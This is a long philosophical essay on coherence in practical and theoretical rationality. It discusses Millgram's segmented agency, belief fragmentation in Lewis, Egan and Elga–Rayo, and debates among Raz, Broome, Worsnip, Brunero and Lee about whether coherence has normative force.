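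Before 1826 Mill believed that he was safe because he had placed his happiness in something that could never run out. His crisis refutes the general claim that such a project keeps a person safe, and his remarks about analysis suggest a mechanism. But one case can't show that people with one great project are more fragile than other people. For that we would need to know how common such crises are among them and among people with scattered ends. Mill came to think that many others had probably passed through a similar state. If most of them had no such project, his own may have had less to do with the crisis than he thought.

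### Changes that no policy foresaw

Millgram's other argument, in *Segmented Agency* (2013), doesn't depend on Mill and begins with how people adapt to their surroundings. Other species specialise by changing their bodies over many generations, for instance by growing long necks to reach high branches. People specialise by learning, so they can specialise much further, and one person can move from one niche to another. Millgram calls them "serial hyperspecializers".

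A human niche is usually a social role with its own standards and vocabulary. An academic philosopher learns which journals, subfields and departments count, and can plan a career around them because they change slowly. But people also have to leave niches, sometimes suddenly and for reasons they couldn't have anticipated.

This is a problem for theories in which stable policies unify an agent. Millgram considers Michael Bratman's the best of these. In Bratman's later work, an agent's policies about what to count as a reason, and how heavily to weigh it, give her life structure over time and determine which desires are really her own. Millgram objects that nobody can prepare a well-considered policy for something they can't foresee.

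He imagines a Jewish professor of philosophy in 1930s Germany who has three policies: to take his doctoral supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making life choices, and to keep politics out of his career decisions. These would serve an academic well in ordinary times. Then the professor loses the right to hold an academic job, and the state forces him to wear a gold star. He hears rumours about what is happening to other Jews whom the authorities have arrested and "resettled", while his supervisor assures him that times are bound to get better. All three policies favour staying, but he needs to abandon them and flee.

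The policies are perfectly coherent, which makes the mistake harder to find. He ignores rumours, even though they are evidence that his supervisor is wrong, and because he doesn't let politics affect his decisions, he also disregards the political events that make the rumours more credible. Links among beliefs can help an agent notice an error, but only if she is willing to treat what she hears as evidence.

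Millgram also cites a real family whose father ran a business in one of the Baltic states before the Second World War. The business was prospering on military contracts, and he passed up opportunities to emigrate. He later described a trap in which a monkey reaches into a cage for a banana and can't pull its closed fist back out. "I'm the monkey," he said. Neither he nor his wife survived the war.

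People therefore need a way to tell when their policies have stopped working, and Millgram thinks this can't be one more policy. He suggests that they rely on signals such as boredom, frustration and the sense that something is going well. Changing policies also takes time. A new policy is weak at first and competes with old habits, so the agent is in conflict with herself for a while. Millgram regards this conflict as a normal part of a successful change, so a temporary fall in coherence can be a sign that the agent is replacing a policy that no longer works.

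The result is a life in segments, each organised around roughly one project. A person who moves to a new niche may be right to discard her old goals and standards, and even to forget most of what she knew. Millgram accepts tight organisation within a segment but objects to treating it as a model for a whole life.

### How a planning theorist could reply

Bratman's account allows an agent to revise one policy in light of the others and, over time, to replace them all, like the sailors in Otto Neurath's comparison who rebuild their ship at sea plank by plank. She can also adopt a broad policy for emergencies, such as "stop, look and listen". Some people have policies for moving between niches, like the employee who switches from professional to domestic standards on the commute home.

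Millgram grants all this but thinks agents eventually meet situations that such policies don't cover. Even if every situation has some policy that would handle it, there may be no single policy that handles them all. A rule that covered everything would have no specific content. He adds that artificial intelligence researchers in the 1980s tried to produce intelligent behaviour from systems of rules and had to give up.

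A better reply relies on habits of reconsidering, which Bratman judges by their long-run results, rather than on a policy that covers everything. A habit doesn't need a list of triggers. The professor also has ends outside his profession, such as staying alive and protecting his family. He couldn't have foreseen the persecution, but he can recognise a threat to those ends, and a sensible planner will reconsider any plan when a threat is that serious. A connection between his career and his other ends could save him.

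This reply seems right about the professor, but we still need to explain what would make him take the rumours seriously. Part of the explanation must be the kind of sensitivity to experience that Millgram has in mind. Bratman could accept that addition, since he doesn't claim that his account is the only model of self-government.

The reply is less convincing for people who turn out to be wrong about their ends. Millgram points out that people often outlive the relevance of their ideals, as communists did. A communist with old friends outside the party can notice what they are giving up for the cause and ask whether it is still worth it. A communist who cares only about the cause has no other end from which to judge it. So the planner's best defence works only for agents who have several ends that matter in their own right.

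### Rawls and Nussbaum on having one end

Rawls makes a general argument against dominant ends. He thinks no such end can settle every choice and still be acceptable. A vague end, such as serving God, settles little until the agent decides what serving God requires. A definite one, such as wealth or power, would settle more, but putting it above everything else seems fanatical. An agent who pursues pleasure, which many activities provide, must still weigh different things against one another, because pleasures differ in kind and some are intense while others last.

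As Reidy explains, Rawls is preparing to argue that justice is compatible with the good and happiness of the people it governs. Rawls's argument against dominant ends is about choice, but it also bears on fragility, because a definite end is harder to reinterpret than a vague one. An agent with a vague end can reinterpret it when one version fails, as Mill did with the improvement of mankind.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum finds a different danger in Sophocles' *Antigone*. Creon, the new king of Thebes, forbids anyone to bury Antigone's brother, who died attacking the city. Antigone buries him anyway, and Creon orders his men to wall her up in a cave, although she is engaged to his son Haemon.

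Nussbaum (2013), in *Sophocles' Antigone*, discusses the suggestion that a wise person should plan her life to avoid conflicts between commitments. Creon avoids them by narrowing what he values. The dead Polynices was his nephew and Antigone is to be his daughter-in-law, but neither tie can conflict with his duty to the city if he gives it no weight of its own. In *Martha Nussbaum*, an interview with the journalist Bill Moyers, Nussbaum observes that Creon defines anyone who opposes the good of the city as an enemy.

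In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Haemon warns Creon that trees that bend in a flood keep their branches, while those that resist are uprooted. Creon doesn't listen, and by the time he gives in, Antigone is dead. Haemon and Creon's wife then kill themselves. Antigone is single-minded too, and the journal *Renovatio* attributes the ruin to both characters' stubbornness. Nussbaum says that by the end of the play Creon has come to see something new.

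Creon's dominant end did not fail, since Thebes survived. But he lost people who had always mattered to him, though he had not counted them among his ends. He would do very well on a measure of coherence that included only the ends he acknowledged, because he had removed everything that could conflict. An agent can therefore shorten the list of ends she acknowledges without reducing what she stands to lose.

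### Dependence on one end, or integration as such?

Millgram means his argument to apply beyond single projects, to any ideal of a life with no loose ends. Whether it does depends on how we read Wiggins's condition that the explanation of why one thing matters should bring in all the others. If each thing matters only because of all the others together, losing any one undermines the rest, and Millgram's warning applies. The Philosophers' Magazine essay describes a sonnet by Mallarmé so tightly composed that moving one word would unravel it, and a life like that would be very fragile. But if each of the others is a further reason, and any one would be enough, the same number of links gives every end alternative support, and the warning does not apply.

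A dominant end isn't always dangerous either. The retired man who wants to be well known in his town would keep running and baking if he stopped caring about fame. Mill, by his own account, had placed his "whole reliance" on reform. His mistake was wanting too little else for its own sake, and he could have corrected it while still putting reform first.

This leaves room for a life with many linked ends, none of them dominant. In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, Kauppinen defends such a life against Amy Berg, who argues that trying to give one's life the unity of a story can be "stultifying and constraining" and make it hard to change course. Kauppinen agrees with Berg that the best lives don't revolve around a single project. He thinks a life is more coherent in the way that matters when its pursuits help one another, as when someone's army experience later makes him a better teacher,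 though the teaching would be worth doing without it. Kauppinen also denies that people should deliberately aim at a good life story, so his advice needn't lead to the constant tightening that worries Millgram.

Some of the links that Kauppinen thinks make a life go better for the person living it also make that life harder to change. He thinks it is better, other things being equal, to stick with a worthwhile commitment when giving it up would defeat the purpose of past efforts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson about a couple who have spent years building a family restaurant as an alternative to the chains. A large company offers to buy it and turn it into a franchise. The money would free them to do other things, but selling would undermine what they had worked for. If the restaurant failed, they could lose the point of those years as well as their income, even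 if they had many other ends.

The argument from unforeseen change also applies to agents with many ends. The German professor needn't have had a dominant end, and his three policies didn't all serve one purpose. But they all depended on universities and the state going on much as before, so one change made them all useless at once.

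## The case for keeping beliefs in separate compartments

Unlike the German professor, someone who used different pictures of the world for different purposes might not have lost all her policies at once. Philosophers call such a person's beliefs fragmented, meaning that they are divided into separate sets that guide her in different situations. Some philosophers argue that fragmentation can protect people from their own mistakes, which would make it more than a defect excused by the limits of human minds.

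### Lewis in Princeton

The standard example comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), which describes three beliefs he once held about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so at most two of these beliefs can be true.

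Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. If you ask him which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

Suppose we try to explain Lewis's behaviour with one body of beliefs that guides everything he does. If it has to be consistent, we must leave out one of the three beliefs, and then we can't explain the behaviour that goes with it. Allowing it to be inconsistent doesn't help much. Egan points out that it isn't clear how anyone would act on a geometrically impossible map. Perhaps they would give up, or choose directions at random. Lewis does neither. He acts on a sensible map in each place, and the only problem is that the two maps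 disagree.

We can easily describe Lewis as having two bodies of belief. In the one that guides him on Nassau Street, the street and the railway both run east–west. In the one that guides him on the train, both run north–south. The belief that they are parallel belongs to both. Egan borrows a comparison from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who thinks of a person's beliefs as an atlas rather than a single map. We also have to say which page Lewis uses where, because otherwise the description would fit someone who used them the other way round, pointing along Nassau Street and across the railway track when asked for north.

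An agent's situation isn't always enough to determine which body of beliefs guides what it does. In an example Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One body of beliefs guides his moves while another guides his advice.

### Why a contradiction doesn't spread

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose Lewis had put his three beliefs together. He could have inferred that the street runs north–south, because he believed that the railway does and that the street is parallel to it. He could also have inferred that the street doesn't run north–south, because he believed that it runs east–west. The first conclusion implies that either the street runs north–south or the trains are free, since an either-or statement is true if one part of it is. The second conclusion rules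 out the first part, so the trains must be free. He could have proved any other statement the same way.

Nobody reasons like this, and one way to explain why is to change the logic. Lewis discusses logicians who reject some classical inferences because the premises are irrelevant to the conclusion. Compartments block the inference without changing the logic. Each body of belief is consistent, so Lewis can reason classically within it, and no argument uses both "north–south" and "east–west" as premises.

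This works only if his conclusions stay in their compartments too. If he noted on the train that Nassau Street runs north–south, and read the note while standing in Nassau Street, he would face a contradiction, and would probably notice his mistake rather than conclude that the trains were free. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, hold that people's minds work this way. People are prompted to revise their beliefs by a conflict within one body of belief, but not necessarily by a conflict between two.

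### Confining a mistake

So far, compartments only explain how inconsistent people get by. Egan goes further, with an argument he first made in 2008 that some believers are better off divided. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the processes that give us beliefs accept things automatically, before we have checked them.
2. These processes are sometimes wrong.
3. In a unified believer, a new belief combines with all the others and guides everything she does. If it is false, she will infer more falsehoods from it, and she may give up true beliefs that conflict with it.
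4. In a divided believer, the new belief may enter only one compartment. It misleads her only when that compartment is guiding her, and she keeps the evidence against it elsewhere.
5. A divided believer can therefore suffer less from the mistake and be better placed to correct it.

There is some evidence for the first step. Mandelbaum (2014) argues that we generally believe what people say even when we know it is false. *Belief* describes a 1993 experiment in which people read a fictional police report under mental load. They recommended longer sentences for the perpetrator when details labelled as false incriminated him, and shorter ones when such details excused him. Perception may work similarly. In *Believing in Perceiving*, Quilty-Dunn considers known illusions, in which people may believe what they seem to see even though they also know it is false.

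Over supper, a neighbour tells the doctor from the earlier sections that the clinic will close in the spring. He is often wrong, but she believes him before she has had time to think. At home she has a letter from the health authority promising to fund the clinic for five years. If her beliefs are unified, she connects the rumour to the letter at once. Because she already takes the closure as a fact, she decides that the authority has broken its promise, stops trusting its other letters, and gives up her lease. If her beliefs are divided, she may fret about the closure whenever she has supper with the neighbour, yet still rely on the letter when she does her accounts. When she finally compares the two, she can still treat the letter as evidence against the rumour.

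Egan compares the states open to people who are stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs. If the doctor can't help believing the rumour, keeping her beliefs divided leaves her wrong in one compartment and right in another, instead of wrong everywhere. A sensible unified believer would do better than a divided one, by giving little credence to the rumour after weighing it against the letter, but that option isn't open to her.

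The case for separate compartments therefore depends heavily on how firmly an automatic belief takes hold. If the neighbour's story only raised her credence in the closure from 5 to 20 per cent, she could keep all her beliefs together and the letter would still have its effect. The police-report experiment shows that false details have some influence on readers, but not that readers believe them outright.

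Egan also discusses beliefs that people have come to doubt on theoretical grounds but still need in practice. Suppose a philosophy student becomes convinced that nothing causes anything, but can't play billiards on that assumption. Egan suggests that it may be rational for her to argue from her new belief in the seminar room and rely on the old one at the billiard table. Dividing her beliefs this way lets her keep both while she finds out which is right.

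### Why limited memory is a different reason

Egan's argument doesn't depend on limits to how much information people can process. If the doctor could instantly work out every consequence of the rumour, a unified mind would lead her to more false beliefs sooner.

Christopher Cherniak argued for compartments in the 1980s. Because people can't go through everything they remember each time they make a decision, he argued, they do better to search a small part of it that is likely to be relevant.

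Keeping beliefs in separate compartments can greatly reduce the work of checking them for consistency. Any two of Lewis's beliefs are consistent, so he could find the conflict only by checking all three together. Someone with 1,000 beliefs has about 166 million such trios to check. If she sorts her beliefs into ten groups of 100 and checks only within each group, she has about 1.6 million, or 1 per cent as many, but she will miss any conflict among beliefs in different groups.

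Which beliefs are grouped together matters as well as the number of groups. Egan, citing Cherniak, gives the example of driving around Baltimore. A driver does well if her beliefs about Baltimore are available and those about New Brunswick aren't, and very badly if the reverse is true. If she had unlimited memory and speed, she could consult both sets without difficulty and wouldn't need to group her beliefs.

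The two arguments can also support different ways of dividing beliefs. To save effort, the doctor should group her beliefs by topic, so that everything about the clinic is together. To confine mistakes, she should group them by source, so that the neighbour's rumours are kept apart from the authority's letters. Grouping by topic would put the rumour beside the letter, where hastily believing the rumour could do the most harm to her trust in the letter.

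### Information for some tasks but not others

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use an "access table" to describe a fragmented mind. The table lists the situations in which a person might have to choose and the information available to her in each.

In their example, Jack seldom sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When he is asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when he is asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he tries and can't come up with it.

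| Jack's situation | Information available to him |
|---|---|
| He has a name and needs the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| He has an apartment and needs the name | Nothing relevant |

To predict what Jack will do, we find the row for his situation and assume he does whatever would best satisfy his desires given the information in that row. He could redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door. If we said simply that he believes she lives in 23-H, or that he doesn't, we would predict one of these wrongly.

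Jack's problem is only one of access, but a table can also represent conflict by giving different answers in different rows. Elga and Rayo (2021) extend the idea to degrees of belief in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. A person has a separate set of credences for each kind of choice and maximises expected utility with whichever set applies. She can then be coherent in every situation she faces but incoherent overall.

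### What compartments cost

The most common drawback of keeping beliefs in separate compartments is failing to use what one knows. Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power to the house went out. The friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead, but it didn't turn on either. The friend knew that the power was off and that computers need electricity. Egan's explanation is that the friend updated their beliefs about the television after the power cut, but not their beliefs about the computer.

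That mistake led to a walk upstairs. The doctor would make a more serious one if she thought of the pharmacy's closure only as family news and signed a long lease without taking it into account.

Some lapses of this kind may not come from compartments. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, based on how people process what they represent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who makes a move without realising that it leads to an easy checkmate. He finds fragmentation a promising account of such cases but "a crude simplification". The player can see the whole board, so it seems wrong to say that he stores the relevant facts separately. He hasn't worked out what follows from them, and a more unified mind wouldn't necessarily help.

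Compartments can also keep evidence from correcting an error. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a dog that learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, experimenters ring the bell without food until the dog stops salivating. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again. This effect, called renewal, also occurs in people, and it has persisted after as many as 160 trials of unlearning. Something similar may explain why attempts to reduce implicit bias, meaning people's automatic associations about social groups, often work at first but soon wear off.

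Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the mind stores several copies of the same belief in different compartments, and that new learning changes only the copy in use at the time. If so, the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change. They suggest that these are beliefs about oneself, such as the belief that one is good, clever or reliable. Each copy can sustain the belief if another changes, which makes the belief robust whether or not it is true.

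The barrier that protects the doctor's letter from the rumour also stops the letter from correcting the rumour, which is awkward for Egan's argument. If she never compares the two, she may go on worrying at supper for years. Compartments help her correct the mistake only if she compares their contents from time to time, preferably when she isn't in a hurry.

Finally, conflicting compartments can expose an agent, like the woman with the rain tickets, to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone on the train offers Lewis a ticket that pays $1 if Nassau Street runs north–south, and he buys it for 90 cents. Later, on Nassau Street, he buys another for 90 cents that pays $1 if the street runs east–west. Each price looked good to him at the time, but he has spent $1.80 and can get back at most $1. This may not happen often, because the seller has to know which map Lewis uses where, and the second ticket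 must not remind him of the first. But an agent can also lose money this way without anyone trying to exploit her. The doctor might renew her lease because of the letter, then put down a deposit on a flat in the city after another supper with her neighbour.

### Are the compartments real?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby describes Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street are inconsistent in the way Lewis's were. Norby agrees that people like Magellan are common, but he thinks that dividing their beliefs into fragments does nothing to explain them.

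Norby first asks what fragments could be, psychologically. Whether we remember something depends on how recently and how often we have recalled it, and on whether anything around us prompts it. You might be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives you the letters "Sal". Each memory has its own prompts, even when many memories belong to the same system in the brain. Norby imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs and aren't arachnids, but also that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might bring only the beliefs about octopuses to mind, so the conflict would go unnoticed. Psychologists would place all these beliefs in one system, for knowledge about animals, so fragments would have to cut across the divisions that psychologists have found.

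Norby argues that if fragments are only a useful way of modelling people, the model is empty. It predicts that someone will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But calling a fragment active just means that it is guiding what she does, so the prediction is only that she acts on the belief when she acts on it. We could make the claim informative by finding out when people recall which beliefs, but those findings would then provide the whole explanation, and we would no longer need fragments.

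A more modest claim is that someone who believes something will act on it in at least some circumstances. Norby objects that people also act, in some circumstances, on things they don't believe. In an example like one of Stalnaker's, you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know his tooth isn't gold, but for the rest of the conversation I act as if it were, so that we can keep talking about the hat.

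Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory directly answers Norby's first objection. They take fragments to be real stores of information that the mind opens and revises separately, and they offer renewal as evidence. Renewal shows that context affects what an animal has available. But it concerns one association at a time, and Norby could say that the first room is just a good prompt for that association. Evidence for compartments would need to show that beliefs become available in groups, so that whatever brings one to mind tends to bring the others too. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also see no important difference between two separate stores and one store that a person can only partly search, and they say they have no idea how to tell a bad search from bad organisation.

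Elga and Rayo, by contrast, make no claim about how the mind works inside. They accept that a table with a separate row for every tiny difference in circumstances would merely list behaviour, so they use rows broad enough to describe the person systematically but narrow enough to account for most of what she does. This seems to meet the charge of emptiness, at least for good tables. Once we have heard Jack's answer to one question, we can use his table to predict what he will do with a misdirected letter, and we could be wrong. Egan agrees that some behaviour should count against describing a person this way, but he regards the right limits on the model as an open and urgent question.

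Elga and Rayo can also answer the gold tooth example, because they reject the modest claim. On their view, we should say that someone believes something only if her table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily associate with believing it. I act as if the tooth were gold in one conversation, but I wouldn't describe it as gold to the police or advise a jeweller to make an offer for it. This leaves the boundary of belief vague, which they accept.

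Norby's criticism does less damage to the claim that division protects people. If each belief simply has its own prompts, a false one will still guide only some of what a person does, and she will still have evidence against it somewhere in memory. But she loses any assurance that the beliefs her mind confines are the unreliable ones, because prompts depend on places, words and recent events, not on reliability. The doctor's rumour, for example, might come to mind everywhere in the village, but the letter only when she opens her filing cabinet.

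### From beliefs to ends

Egan leaves desires aside as "a different can of worms", but part of his argument seems to apply to ends, since people can pick those up automatically too. Suppose the doctor hears a stirring talk at a conference and suddenly wants to give up medicine for research. If this new end guides only what she says at the conference dinner, she won't resign that evening. On Monday she will still have her old ends and can judge the new one by them.

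She can't check a final end against evidence as she could check the rumour. The letter gave her reason to think the rumour false, but both research and treating patients may be worth wanting. The comparison works better for instrumental ends, since they rest on beliefs. If she had started learning Portuguese to take a job in Lisbon that didn't exist, evidence could have corrected her mistake.

Ends also compete for limited resources in a way that beliefs do not. Lewis could keep both of his maps for life without either taking resources from the other. If the doctor promises her Saturdays to her parents when she is at home and to the hospital when she is at work, she can't keep both promises, even if she keeps them in separate compartments. She could avoid that particular clash by pursuing her ends at different times, as people do in Millgram's segmented lives, but she would have to put one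 of them off.

Separating her beliefs also does not make her ends less dependent on one another. If the clinic closes and it was her only way of living near her parents, she loses that too, even if she never thinks about the clinic and her parents together. The man who sings, grows tomatoes and writes letters is safe from this kind of loss, even if he thinks about all three at once, because none of these ends depends on the others. Egan's argument supports keeping some information apart, but it does not support choosing unconnected ends.

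Compartments can even keep an agent from seeing the best plan when her ends do support one another. Suppose again that the clinic pays so badly that neither of the doctor's two ends would justify the pay cut alone, though both together would. If she thinks about her career only at work and about her parents only at home, she will turn the clinic down both times, because the one end she is considering won't seem worth the pay cut.

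## The view that coherence has no authority of its own

The doctor who turns the clinic down twice, because she never thinks about her two ends together, misses a job she had good reason to take. Some philosophers think this is the only thing wrong with her decision. On their view, incoherence is a problem when it goes with some other mistake, such as overlooking a good reason, but nobody has a reason to make their ends and beliefs fit together for its own sake. Kiesewetter's *Review of Fitting Things Together* describes two conceptions of rationality that have dominated recent work, one based on coherence among a person's attitudes and the other on reasons.

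### Raz on ends and means

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that people's reasons come from what is worth doing, whether or not they have made it their end. In one of his examples, Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, so she also has a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends. But a man who sets out to kill an innocent person has no reason to buy poison. Under Raz's facilitative principle, which covers both cases, anyone who has an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow one of the possible plans that would let them do it.

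Yet people who ignore the means to their own ends do seem irrational. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. According to Raz, she isn't functioning properly as an agent, because she fails to act on what she herself takes to be a reason. This is true even if the car turns out to be a wreck and she was lucky not to buy it. The abilities she lacks are general ones that people also need to stop dithering, stick to a decision and reopen it when necessary. Raz therefore sees no need for a special kind of rationality for means and ends.

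He also denies that she has a reason to remove the mismatch as such. People who find a contradiction among their beliefs learn that at least one belief is false, but they already knew that some of their beliefs were false. "Big deal!" he writes. The discovery is more useful when it narrows the search to a few beliefs, though it still doesn't show which one to drop. He thinks the same is true of intentions, if logic applies to them at all.

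In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz adds that someone can intend an end without intending any means to it and not be irrational. He might intend to retire to the seaside in 20 years without planning any steps towards it. A smoker who believes that the only way to give up is to stop at once may need time to work up the courage.

On Raz's view, people's reasons can easily remain when a means fails. If the clinic closes, it is still worthwhile for the doctor to live near her parents, so she has a reason to follow any other workable plan that would get her there. People can also have reasons to provide for ends they don't have yet. Raz's example is Betty, who chooses to live in a big city because of its many cultural activities, although modern dance is the only one she regularly takes an interest in. If she ever tired of dance, she would have many other activities to turn to.

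### Does incoherence always come with another fault?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny extended this scepticism to consistency among intentions. In *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, Lee (2025) counts him and Raz as the chief defenders of the view that the requirement of means-end coherence is a myth.

Suppose the doctor intends to spend Saturday with her parents and also to work at the hospital that day. If her patients need her more, she shouldn't intend to visit her parents. If her parents need her more, she shouldn't intend to work. Whichever intention she should drop, the reasons that bear on that Saturday explain why, and a rule against inconsistent intentions has nothing left to explain. The argument about means is similar:

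1. Suppose someone intends an end, believes a certain means is necessary, and doesn't intend the means.
2. If her reasons require her to pursue the end, they also require the means, so she should intend it.
3. If her reasons count decisively against the end, perhaps because the means would cost too much, she shouldn't intend the end.
4. Either way, one of her attitudes was already at fault, and we can say so without mentioning coherence.

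The argument leaves out optional ends. Suppose the clinic and the hospital are equally good. The doctor intends to take the clinic job and knows that she must sign the contract by Friday, but she doesn't intend to sign. Her reasons allow her to choose the clinic, and they also allow her not to sign, since the hospital is just as good. Her attitudes seem to be at fault only in combination. A sceptic can reply that an intention she won't carry out is useless, so she has no reason to keep it. This reply works if she is certain not to sign, but if she still might, the intention could get her the job.

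Beliefs also pose a problem for this view. If the doctor has made 300 diagnoses this year, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. She has good evidence for each diagnosis and good evidence that they aren't all correct, so her beliefs are each reasonable but together inconsistent. This counts against the claim that incoherence always involves some other fault, although it supports Raz's claim that a contradiction needn't be a reason to change one's mind.

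Way (2022), reviewing Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, calls the claim the "Guarantee Hypothesis". Way and Worsnip both think it fails in some cases. Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* takes a position in between, according to a review of the same title. He agrees with Kolodny that there is no reason to avoid incoherence as such, but he thinks incoherence always involves irrationality and tries to explain this in terms of the person's reasons. He therefore needs to find a faulty attitude even in the cases that look like exceptions.

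### Broome's requirements

In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) also denies that ends create reasons. But he thinks a person is necessarily irrational if she intends an end, believes that it needs a certain means, believes that the means will come about only if she intends it, and yet doesn't intend the means. The third condition excludes cases like that of a queen who must be awake at six to catch a plane but is getting up at five anyway to feed her corgis. She needn't also intend to be awake at six.

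The coherence requirement applies to the whole combination of attitudes, so a would-be murderer who doesn't intend to buy poison can satisfy it by giving up the intention to murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* credits Stephen Darwall with a similar idea, a requirement of coherence that implies nothing about what reasons people have.

Raz objects that this still leaves the murderer with a reason to buy poison. If he has a reason either to give up his end or to buy poison, he has a reason to do each, because each would satisfy the requirement. Broome thinks this inference is invalid. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you and killing yourself would each prevent hunger, but you have no reason to kill yourself.

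Raz replies that you may have such a reason, though one so weak that mentioning it would normally mislead. But then Broome could say that the murderer's reason to buy poison is also too weak to mention. Raz would have to show that a reason to be coherent must be stronger than that.

In 2005, Broome was undecided whether people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Shackel reports that by 2013 Broome thought they did, although he rejected the arguments he considered.

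Rationality in Broome's sense does not measure robustness. In *Rationality versus normativity* (2021), he argues that how rational a person is depends only on her mind. If she posts a borrowed book back to her friend and it gets lost without her knowing, she is no less rational than if it had arrived. Similarly, two doctors might have exactly the same ends, beliefs and plans, and both count on finding work at a hospital if their clinics close. If one hospital still has a vacancy and the other filled its vacancy yesterday, the doctors are equally coherent, but only the first could keep practising medicine if her clinic closed.

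### Worsnip on what to consider together

In *Which Reasons?* (2021), Fogal and Worsnip argue that coherence can't be identified with responding to any kind of reasons. In his book, Worsnip tries to say what it is instead. As Way explains, Worsnip starts from the fact that people find it hard to hold incoherent attitudes once they are aware of them all at once. He defines a set of attitudes as incoherent if part of what it is to have them is being disposed to revise at least one when aware of them all.

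This seems to fit the philosopher David Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, which show that compartments can hide incoherence without removing it. He could keep all three as long as he didn't consider them together, but they were incoherent all along because he would have revised one if he had done so.

Kolodny challenged defenders of coherence to say what part it plays in deliberation. Someone who wonders whether it will rain thinks about the clouds, not about whether believing in rain would make her coherent. Worsnip answers that coherence affects which options people consider. Someone deciding whether to attend a conference in Auckland, which she can reach only by flying, treats whether to go and whether to fly as one question. Worsnip thinks the incoherence of intending to go without intending to fly gives her a reason to leave that combination out of the options she considers.

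Way suggests the simpler explanation that she can't get to Auckland without flying. That fact is a good reason to ignore the option, and she doesn't need to think about her attitudes. He grants that it isn't clear how to extend this to every case. He would rather say that incoherence is itself a reason against a combination of attitudes. Kolodny also asked what the reason to be coherent is. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023) reply in *Notes to Structural Rationality* that there needn't be a single one, and that it would be enough if each requirement of coherence had some reason in its favour.

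On either account, the doctor who turns the clinic down twice makes the mistake of treating one question as two. But Way's explanation is enough to show why that mistake matters, because one job would serve both her ends whether or not she notices.

### When incoherence pays

The philosopher John Brunero accepts that means-end incoherence is irrational but denies that there is always a reason to avoid it. On his view, as Lee describes it, the function of beliefs is to be true and the function of intentions is to produce action, much as the function of the liver is to filter blood. Suppose someone intends to visit Venice, believes he must buy a ticket, and doesn't intend to buy one. Then either he won't go or his belief about tickets is false. Either his intention or his belief is sure to fail to fulfill its function, but that doesn't give him a reason to change it.

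Brunero supports this with the case of Professor Henri Liable. Henri sincerely plans to get his new course certified, and he knows that he must contact the administrators to do it, but he doesn't intend to contact them. His head of department is good at detecting sincere plans, so the plan earns Henri goodwill. His failure to follow through makes him less likely to get more departmental work. The incoherence benefits him, and he would lose one of these advantages if he removed it.

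Lee replies that Henri is still open to criticism. "I shall visit Venice, and I must buy a ticket to do so, so I shall buy a ticket" is valid reasoning, and breaking a valid rule is a fault even when it benefits the person who breaks it. If the head of department asked about the certification, Henri couldn't defend himself by saying that avoiding administrators suits him. Lee adds that every rational agent has a reason to avoid such criticism.

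But Brunero already agrees that Henri is irrational, so the dispute is about whether Henri ought to change. Lee defends the strong claim that people always ought to be means-end coherent. A wish to avoid criticism seems too weak to support that claim, since Henri might happily accept some criticism in return for fewer committees.

A harder case for Lee is a smoker who can't give up his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy cigarettes to do so. He can become coherent only by intending to buy them. Lee says rationality still requires coherence, but it might be more reasonable for the smoker to stay incoherent because smoking endangers his health. A sceptic could accept nearly all of this. If it is more reasonable to be incoherent, the requirement at least no longer settles what the smoker should do.

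Brunero also worries that a reason to be coherent would be a reason to change one's beliefs without evidence. After the clinic closes, the doctor could make her attitudes coherent by persuading herself that another village job is bound to turn up. Lee answers that someone can recognise a reason to take a means without intending to take it, and so may not be incoherent. That is true, but Brunero's worry still applies to people who are incoherent.

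### Conflicts that leave regret

Value pluralists have a different objection to coherence. They hold that there are many distinct values, which often conflict, so a person whose ends fit together perfectly may have left out something that matters. Bernard Williams thought it a serious mistake to believe that all goods and ideals can be combined without loss. Isaiah Berlin held a similar view.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Suppose the doctor has promised to have supper with her father on his birthday, and a patient suddenly needs her. She rightly goes to the patient. If two of her beliefs conflicted, she would simply give one up, as she would stop believing the rumour about the clinic if she learned that it was false. But she still regrets missing supper, and thinks she should apologise and make it up to her father.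 On Williams's view, her regret is a sign that her promise still counted after she had decided what to do.

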